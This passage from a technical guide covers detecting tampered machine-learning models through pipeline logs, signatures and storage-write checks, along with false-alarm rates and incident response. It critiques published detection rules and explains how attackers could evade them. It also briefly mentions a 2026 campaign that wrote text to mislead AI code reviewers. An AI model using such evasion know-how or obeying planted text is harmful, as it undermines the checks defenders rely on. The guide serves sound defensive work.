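None of these joins would catch a model from a successful run that loaded a poisoned training library, because all its records would agree.

### Starting from signatures and storage writes

The matcher described so far starts from promotions, so it cannot detect an attack that has not yet led to one. Two further checks start from earlier events.

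The first takes each signing event and looks for the run behind it. For keyless signatures, the payments company can monitor the transparency log as follows:

1. Fetch the log's latest signed root and check that the tree still contains every entry from the last visit.
2. Download the new entries and keep those whose certificates name the fraud-scorer release workflow.
3. Find the run that requested each certificate. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub workflows can include the run's address, which makes this a simple lookup.
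4. Raise an alert if the run does not exist, if it failed, or if it signed more than it should have.

Run 2208 should sign the manifest, the provenance and the test report. A fourth signature under its identity could mean that code inside the run used its token for something else.

Reading every new entry takes more work than using a search page, but the company then doesn't depend on the log operator's search tool to return every relevant entry. The company could also look for repository names that resemble its own, which a search for the exact name would miss.

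This check is especially useful for exposing runs that an attacker has deleted, as the LiteLLM attacker did in October. A run's entry in a transparency log remains after the run is deleted, so the entry would point to a run that no longer existed. GitHub's deletion event would also give the run's identifier, its commit and the account that deleted the run.

An attacker who signs with a copied key can still avoid this check, and the main matcher could then raise NO_RUN only after the model reached the registry.

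The second check takes each write to model storage and looks for a registration:

```
for each write W to model storage:
    versions = registered versions whose files are at W.address

    if versions is not empty and W.time is after registration:
        alert WRITE_AFTER_REGISTRATION
    else if no registration follows within a day:
        record UNREGISTERED_WRITE
```

Nothing should write to the address of a registered model, so the first alert should have a high severity even if the version is not in use. It would have flagged version 44 when the intruder replaced the weights, before anyone promoted them. The second result is usually harmless, because failed and rejected training runs leave files behind, but it is worth investigating if the write came from an account that no pipeline job uses.

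Databricks makes part of this check easier. After a team uploads a Unity Catalog model and calls `finalizeModelVersion`, the files become read-only. Databricks logs each temporary credential it issues for a version's files and whether it allows reading or writing, so the log should show no write credentials issued after that point. But someone with direct access to the cloud bucket doesn't need a Databricks credential, so the customer also has to watch the cloud provider's storage log.

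Once a customer enables Azure's storage log, it records uploads as `PutBlob`, along with the authentication method and the software that made the request, according to Microsoft. For Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson recommend turning on Google Cloud's Data Access audit logs.

Checking for a single event name can also miss writes to storage. Upload tools often split a large file into parts, and the storage service then records different events, ending with `CompleteMultipartUpload` in Amazon S3 or `PutBlockList` in Azure. Fraud-scorer's weights are a few hundred megabytes, large enough for many tools to split, so a check that looked only for `PutObject` might never detect them. Copying a file from another address produces yet another event.

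### Published detection rules

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson wrote that there was a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of machine-learning platforms. Several organisations have since published rules that a company can use as a start. None of the rules described here compares a promoted model's digest with the output of a run.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unsigned artifact push to registry detected in pipeline* is the closest rule to a signature check. It raises a high-severity alert when someone uploads an artefact to a registry without a signature from cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. It would flag an unsigned run early, but a signature from any signer would satisfy it. Teams usually sign a container image just after uploading it, so a rule like this also needs a short delay before it reports a missing signature.

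#### IBM's Azure and SageMaker queries

Hawkins published queries to detect the file-replacement attacks that IBM's team carried out on Azure and SageMaker.

The Azure query searches the storage log for uploads and downloads. It also searches for events in which someone reads a model entry or the details of a datastore (a saved link to a storage account). It joins the two sets of events by subscription (roughly a billing account) and resource group (a folder for related cloud services). As a starting point for an investigation, the results show the user account, the replaced files and the model's name.

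The query's weakness is its join. A data science team may share one resource group, and its members read models and upload files all day. If a group had 20 uploads and 30 model reads in the period searched, joining on those two fields alone would give 20 × 30 = 600 pairs, most of which could be unrelated. The query could also miss an attack if the model's storage account were in a different resource group from the workspace. Joining on the storage address would be far more precise, and recomputing the digest would show whether the file had changed.

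The SageMaker query looks for one identity that makes five calls from one IP address within 24 hours: `ListModels`, `DescribeModel`, `GetObject`, `PutObject` and `GetBucketVersioning`. These calls suggest that someone listed the models, looked one up, downloaded it and uploaded a replacement. A companion query for model theft leaves out `PutObject`.

The query matches what IBM's testers did more closely than what an attacker has to do. Someone who already knows where fraud-scorer's weights are stored can replace them with a single write, without listing any models. An attacker could also spread the calls over two days or two stolen accounts. The query looks for `PutObject` but not for the events that a multipart upload leaves. `ListModels` and `DescribeModel` cover models set up for deployment, but SageMaker's registry has separate calls, `ListModelPackages` and `DescribeModelPackage`, so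 an intruder who explored only the registry would not match.

A data scientist updating a model by hand might well make all five calls in a day. Hawkins shows that the queries found IBM's own simulated attacks but gives no figures for false alarms.

Another of Hawkins's queries has a stronger basis. It looks for someone who lists SageMaker's notebook machines, creates a startup script, attaches it to a machine, and stops and restarts that machine. IBM's version of the attack needs nearly all of these steps, so an intruder using it would find it hard to skip them. Replacing a stored model takes only one step, and the alert on any write after registration is a simpler way to detect that and harder to avoid.

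For MLflow, Hawkins suggests searching the server's access log for the name of IBM's testing tool, requests that search model versions, and requests that download files. The tool's name would identify only a careless intruder. Both kinds of request are part of ordinary work, so they would help mainly when they came from an unfamiliar account or address.

#### Elastic's rule for untrusted models

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service through which companies run AI models in their applications. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered*, from a company that makes search and security software, watches for four calls that bring a model into Bedrock or make one available there:

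- `CreateModelImportJob`
- `CreateCustomModelDeployment`
- `CreateMarketplaceModelEndpoint`
- `RegisterMarketplaceModelEndpoint`

The rule runs every five minutes and raises a medium-severity alert, with a risk score of 47, for any of these calls that succeeds.

Although the rule has "untrusted" in its title, its query does not check where the model came from, who made it or whether the caller had permission. An approved import by the company's own pipeline therefore gets the same alert and score as an intruder's. Elastic leaves those checks to the investigator. Its guide recommends checking for a change request, confirming that the source bucket belongs to the company, and looking for later requests to the new model. It lists planned imports and automated deployments as expected false positives.

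The rule would be more useful as the first step of a matcher. Each of the four calls in effect registers or deploys a model, so the company could look up the model's source address, compute the digest and search for a matching run. It would then need no alert for an import with a complete explanation, and could rate any other import well above medium severity.

#### MITRE's strategy for poisoned pipelines

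MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Its *Detection Strategy for Poisoned Pipeline Execution via SaaS CI/CD Workflows* (DET0533, 2025) covers attacks that start with a change to a pipeline. It looks for runs that come from a copied repository and have suspicious text, such as encoded commands, in the pull request or commit message, along with risky triggers or heavy use of secrets. An odd artefact or data sent to an outside address then counts as confirmation.

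Combining several signs is sensible because outside contributors to open-source projects often start harmless runs from copied repositories. The strategy would also have drawn attention to the kind of trigger that TanStack's attackers used. It fits the later stage of that attack less well, because legitimate merges started the poisoned release runs. An attacker who uses a maintainer's account, as in the keyv attack, does not need a copied repository.

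DET0533 is an outline for a rule, and each company has to choose its own limits for values such as the time between a pull request and its run, the rate at which a run uses secrets, and the entropy of an artefact. Entropy measures how random a file's bytes look, and encoded data scores higher than ordinary text or code.

The entropy limit works poorly for machine learning. Base64, a common way to write data as text, uses 64 characters, so it can reach at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of entropy per byte. A compressed model file comes close to the maximum of 8. A limit low enough to catch a Base64 payload would therefore flag every compressed model that fraud-scorer's pipeline produces. The payments company could apply the limit to logs and small text files but not to the weights.

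MITRE's strategy does not mention model registries or promotions. It might explain why a run is suspicious, but the company would still need the matcher to find out whether that run's model went live.

Elastic has also released a free tool that examines changes to pipeline files before they run. It searches each change for more than 50 known warning signs, such as a workflow that prints its secrets, and then uses the AI model Claude to classify the change as benign, suspicious or malicious. The tool works with GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps. It can send its verdicts to one searchable index, where a company could spot the same account making suspicious changes on two platforms.

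Elastic tested its warning signs for the tool on 19 malicious examples modelled on real incidents, but on only four benign ones, which is too few to estimate how often the tool would raise false alarms. An attacker may also write text to mislead the AI model. Elastic's review of past attacks includes a February 2026 campaign that tried this against AI code reviewers.

The tool does not check model registries either, but the matcher could use its verdicts. If each verdict included the commit, the payments company could raise the severity of alerts about models whose release workflows had recently changed in a suspicious way.

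## False alarms, missing logs and response

Somebody has to investigate the matcher's alerts, and most of those alerts will have an innocent explanation, because honest promotions vastly outnumber malicious ones.

### How many alarms are real

In this invented example, the payments company promotes 400 models a month across all its products, and in two years an attacker gets one malicious model promoted. A detection rule catches that promotion but also flags 2% of the legitimate ones:

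400 × 24 = 9,600 promotions

9,599 × 0.02 ≈ 192 false alarms

An alarm therefore has a 1 in 193 chance of being real. Lowering the false-alarm rate changes the odds a great deal:

| Legitimate promotions flagged | False alarms in two years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 192 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 51% |

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without accounting for how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with an imagined network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than one innocent record in 100,000. Axelsson thought people would tolerate at most half their alarms being false. Studies of operators in power stations and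 paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in the system by the time false alarms reached that share.

For the payments company, the greater danger of false alarms is that someone who has closed a hundred harmless ones will close the real one just as quickly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded analysts start to skim by severity or suppress whole groups of alerts. The time spent on false alarms is a smaller problem. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigations, found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert, so 192 false alarms would take 32 to 64 hours over two years.

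Real security teams face similar odds. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one security centre received over four years. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business reason.

### Five causes of false alarms

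Many of the matcher's false alarms will also be benign triggers. A manual rollback is a typical example. When an on-call engineer rolls fraud-scorer back to version 40, that version's tests are a month old and the CI service may no longer have a record of its run. The matcher should look for the rollback approval that the reviewer signed in advance, and use its own saved record of the run that produced version 40. If nobody signed an approval, the alarm is correct even if version 40 is a good model.

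Retried runs can make a sound model look as if it failed its tests. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran about 1.1% of them, not counting builds that restarted only because a maintainer had to approve them. In two-thirds of the rerun builds, at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code, often because of an unreliable test or a network fault. If the payments company retried runs at that rate and the matcher always read the wrong attempt, it would raise about 100 false alarms in two years.

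GitHub lets developers rerun selected jobs, so training may succeed on the first attempt and evaluation on the second. To avoid false alarms in these cases, the matcher needs the attempt number stored with each job's result and should use the digest of the model weights to link the results. It should accept the second evaluation result if that job tested the promoted weights and the first attempt failed for a technical reason, such as a lost connection. It should still raise an alert if the model scored too low and then passed on a retry.

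Imported models trigger the NO_RUN alert unless they came through an import run. Many will predate the company's matcher, so the company should put every older model still eligible for production through an import run before turning the alert on. An import run can't establish who trained a model.

Clock differences can put events in the wrong order. For example, an evaluation might end at 10:30:02 by the CI service's clock, and the promotion that follows might be recorded at 10:30:01 because the registry's clock runs a few seconds slow. The matcher would then raise a false alarm because the tests appear to have finished after the promotion. Synchronised clocks and a tolerance of a few seconds would prevent most of these alarms. A stronger fix is to include the digest of the test report in the reviewer's signed approval, which shows that the report existed before the approval without relying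 on timestamps.

The matcher should use the time at which the repository received a commit. This is safer than the time written in the commit, which the author can set. Elastic describes campaigns linked to North Korea in which attackers backdated commits to make malicious files look old and trusted. Some of those commits referred to infrastructure that did not exist on the claimed date.

Repackaging can change a model's digest without changing its weights. For example, compressing the same files twice may give different bytes because many archive formats store file times. The company should package fraud-scorer before testing and signing it. If a team has to repackage it later, it should do so in a separate run that records the digests before and after, so the matcher can trace the new file to the original run. This would not work for quantising, which alters the weights.

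### Exceptions that nobody removes

Adding an exception is quicker than fixing the matcher, so a tired engineer might tell it to ignore every promotion by the on-call account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) tracked exceptions in Sigma, a public collection of rules for finding attacks in computer logs. Over nine years, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 87% of exceptions were still in force three years after they were added.

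Maintainers did not review the riskiest exceptions any sooner. An exception to the only rule for an attack technique lasted about as long as one where other rules also covered the technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that an exception removes the alert that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. This fits their data, though they did not test it directly.

One Sigma rule looks for a step that ransomware often takes just before it encrypts files. The rule has an exception for everything in Windows' Program Files folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace this exception with the specific programs they need. The exception has not changed in three and a half years.

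These figures come from an automated method that was right in 48 of the 58 cases where a hand check reached a verdict. They also describe a public collection, and a company may manage its own rules better. An attacker without special rights could satisfy about 64% of the path-based Sigma exceptions by choosing a suitable file name. A model registry can have the same weakness. If the payments company told its matcher to ignore models whose names began with "legacy-", anyone who could register a model could choose such a name. Each alert exception should therefore cover a single digest and expire, like an exception to the promotion gate. It should also apply to only one alert and have an owner.

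### Logs that are missing or altered

A matcher may also raise no alerts because it isn't receiving the records it needs. The large cloud providers generally do not log reads and writes of individual stored files until the customer turns this on, partly because the logs are large and cost money to keep. Without these logs, the matcher could still detect that someone had swapped version 44's weights, because it recomputes the digest, but it could not show which account had swapped them or what else that account had changed. The company should log every write to model storage, and both reads and writes of its training data.

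Some logs may be gone by the time an attacker uses a leaked credential. GitHub keeps a project's build history for three months by default, according to Ge and Zhang. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update*, about an attack on the company in 2025, cites an average of 11 days between the theft of a credential and its use, which a three-month history would cover. But the attacker in LiteLLM's second compromise used the leaked master key 136 days after its exposure, when such a history would no longer have included the day of the leak.

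The matcher needs only each run's identifier, attempt number, commit, step results and digests. These take up a few kilobytes, so the payments company can keep them for as long as anyone could promote the model or roll back to it. The company doesn't need to keep full logs that long, but it should keep them for at least a year, since an investigator may need details that nobody expected to matter.

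If a registry entry lacks a run identifier, the matcher can still find the run by its output digest, but older pipelines may have recorded neither. The registration job should refuse any model that is missing the identifier or the digest. For models already in storage, the company can compute digests now as a baseline, which will expose any later change but not earlier tampering.

Intruders also delete records. LiteLLM's attacker removed the records of the release runs, and the attacker who entered Grafana Labs' repositories in 2025 deleted workflow runs and pull requests. The payments company should therefore copy its events within seconds to a separate account, run by different administrators, where nobody can change or delete them for a fixed period. It can also chain the records together:

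*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by record *n*)

Each record's digest depends on the one before it, so editing record 500 would change digest 500 and all the later ones. If the company saves the latest digest somewhere else every hour, an intruder can't rewrite older records without causing a mismatch with a saved digest.

A protected copy preserves only what the original system sent. An intruder who controls the CI service could turn logging off or send false events, so the company should also set alerts for missing events. Fraud-scorer has a run every night, so a night with no logged run suggests a problem with the run or its log.

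### An intruder whose records all agree

Even with complete and unaltered logs, the matcher would not detect an attacker who got malicious code into an approved run, or who held stolen tokens for both an engineer and a reviewer. These attacks create no disagreements in the logs for the matcher to find, so tightening its rules would not help.

Evidence from outside the pipeline, such as alerts from decoy credentials (canary tokens), can sometimes reveal such an attack. These credentials look like real keys but have no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains how they exposed the 2025 intruder. The company had hidden fake AWS keys among its GitHub secrets. The attacker stole the secrets and ran a tool to see which ones worked, triggering an alert when the tool tried a fake key. The alert identified the entry point, and the team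 contained the intrusion within minutes.

The decoys reveal an intruder only once that person is inside and tries one. Some free versions do not work against the tool this attacker ran, because it recognises them without contacting AWS. Several employees set off decoys by accident before Grafana Labs announced them. Announcing them reduced false alarms, but a dishonest employee would then know to avoid them.

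Fraud-scorer's results can provide further evidence. Customers and banks report fraud weeks after a payment, in records that an intruder in the pipeline may be unable to edit. The company could compare these reports with the model's scores for each merchant. It could also score the same payments with the old and new versions of the model, and investigate any merchant whose scores fell sharply. A legitimate improvement could also cause such a fall, so it would not prove an attack.

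Other checks take little effort. A reviewer can confirm an approval by phone, which would expose a stolen token. The network provider's records may show a training machine contacting an unfamiliar server. A clean rebuild could expose an altered library. An attacker who evaded all these checks might remain undetected until the model caused visible harm.

### What practitioners and researchers have measured

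*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 meeting where researchers and 18 practitioners from 17 organisations discussed supply-chain security. One participant warned that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots." Participants wanted to observe builds and automatically compare them with past ones to find signs of tampering. They thought people would still have to judge the results, because a developer may recognise an anomaly that a script misses. They also discussed keeping all build data for the life of a project, which would require a lot of storage.

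For fraud-scorer, a comparison with past runs might cover the packages a run downloads, the servers it contacts and the secrets it uses. Training time would be a weaker sign, because it changes with the amount of data. The summit produced opinions and suggestions, but no figures for how often such comparisons catch an attack.

Research offers little more guidance. *What Happened in This Pipeline?* (2025) notes that researchers have studied build logs far less than the logs of live services. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools for screening security alerts and found that only a small share had evidence from production use. At the security centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the team detected most successful attacks on the same day, but investigations took 53 days on average. The study's alerts came from network monitoring, not pipelines, and covered a period with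 only 11 successful attacks.

No published study appears to give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a typical detection time for unauthorised promotions in a model registry. The 2% and 0.1% in the example are therefore invented, and a company has to measure its own rates.

If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the payments company would therefore need about 3,000 legitimate promotions without a false alarm, which would take seven and a half months. Showing a rate below 0.01% would take more than six years. The company can also test detection by promoting harmless models with deliberate faults in an isolated copy of the registry. Thirty detections in a row would suggest that the matcher misses fewer than 10% of such faults, but wouldn't show how well it detects attacks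 that the testers hadn't thought of.

### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies that the TanStack attack reached in May 2026. Its pipeline installed a malicious package automatically, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack*. The review by Grafana Labs gives this timeline, in UTC:

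| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malicious code runs on Grafana's build machines and steals credentials |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker makes a first commit through a stolen bot account |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | The security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | The team confirms the breach |
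| 16 May, 21:10 | The team finishes suspending all its GitHub applications |
| 17 May, 23:23 | The team confirms that it has replaced or suspended the last credential at risk |
| 18 May, 03:08 | The company begins to freeze non-critical code changes and deployments |

The malicious code ran less than two minutes after the first bad TanStack packages reached npm, and about half an hour before the first public warning. Grafana noticed it the same day and replaced many credentials. It missed one because it had wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected (Grafana Labs, 2026).

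An attacker used the missed credential to copy all of Grafana Labs' repositories. The team learned of the breach from the ransom demand, 49 hours after the first malicious commit, and the company refused to pay. Grafana Labs does not mention a canary alert in its 2026 review, although decoys had worked well the year before.

Within two hours of confirming the breach, the team had suspended or replaced all the credentials it knew were affected. Dealing with every credential the attacker might have reached took about 30 hours, and the freeze began more than three hours after that. Suspending the GitHub applications had probably already stopped much of the automation, but a company worried about a harmful model should stop promotions much sooner.

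Grafana's statement that nobody altered its codebase is too broad. Its own timeline includes malicious commits, and the team reverted code changes from accounts linked to the attacker. Mandiant, the outside security company that investigated, limited its conclusion to Grafana's public repositories and the production repositories that supply its users.

Grafana's engineers looked for unauthorised changes by scanning 1,200 repositories and carrying out 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository. If they had already recorded which credentials each workflow could reach, it would have been easier to find the one that the first response missed.

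### The order of response

Suppose the matcher flags version 44 of fraud-scorer an hour after it goes live, because someone swapped its weights before the promotion. The payments company should respond in this order:

1. Stop all promotions and deployments, and keep servers from reloading models from the affected storage. If the company already knows that an intruder holds a particular credential, it should cancel that one immediately. It also needs a separate, tested way to restore a model during the freeze. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), a later review of the 2025 attack, notes that a deployment freeze delayed the company's own public statement, because the same automation published its website.

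2. Return to the last verified version. This is version 41, because version 43 failed its evaluation and version 42 came from a laptop. Before loading it, the company checks that a protected copy still has the digest 7d1e and that the intruder did not have access during run 2208. If it can't establish this, it may have to use an older model or simple fraud rules for a while. It should then rescore the payments that version 44 handled, since replacing the model doesn't undo the decisions it made.

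3. Preserve the logs. The company copies records from the CI service, registry, storage, cloud accounts and login system before any of them expire. It also saves the swapped file, e07a, without loading it, and copies the disks and memory of affected machines before anyone wipes them. In 2025, Grafana Labs also searched for "dangling" commits, which no branch points to and which an ordinary look at the repository would miss.

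4. Find every model from the affected runs. For version 44, the search starts with the account that replaced the weights and covers every other file it wrote. If the intruder also reached a build machine, the company adds all the runs that used that machine, its cache or its credentials while the intruder had access. It then adds any run that used an output from those runs, and repeats the search until it finds no more. Each model on the resulting list stays out of production until someone has cleared it.

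5. Revoke the credentials. The list should include every credential that an affected run could have read, even if nothing shows that the intruder took it. GitHub's job events can help the company to compile it. The company should cancel the old credentials before issuing new ones, issue the new ones only to clean machines, and test that the old ones no longer work. After the 2025 attack, Grafana combined manual checks with a scanning tool for such a test.

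6. Rebuild the pipeline and the models. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, warns that removing a malicious package does not contain an attack, and that the company should treat the machine that ran it as already breached. The payments company should set up new build machines with empty caches, install packages with known digests, and retrain any affected model from data it has checked. Each new model then goes through the normal tests and promotion gate.

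The company can lift the freeze one pipeline at a time, as Grafana did with its repositories in 2026. Grafana reopened each repository only after a full review and a move to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The first reopened on 26 May, eight days after the freeze began.
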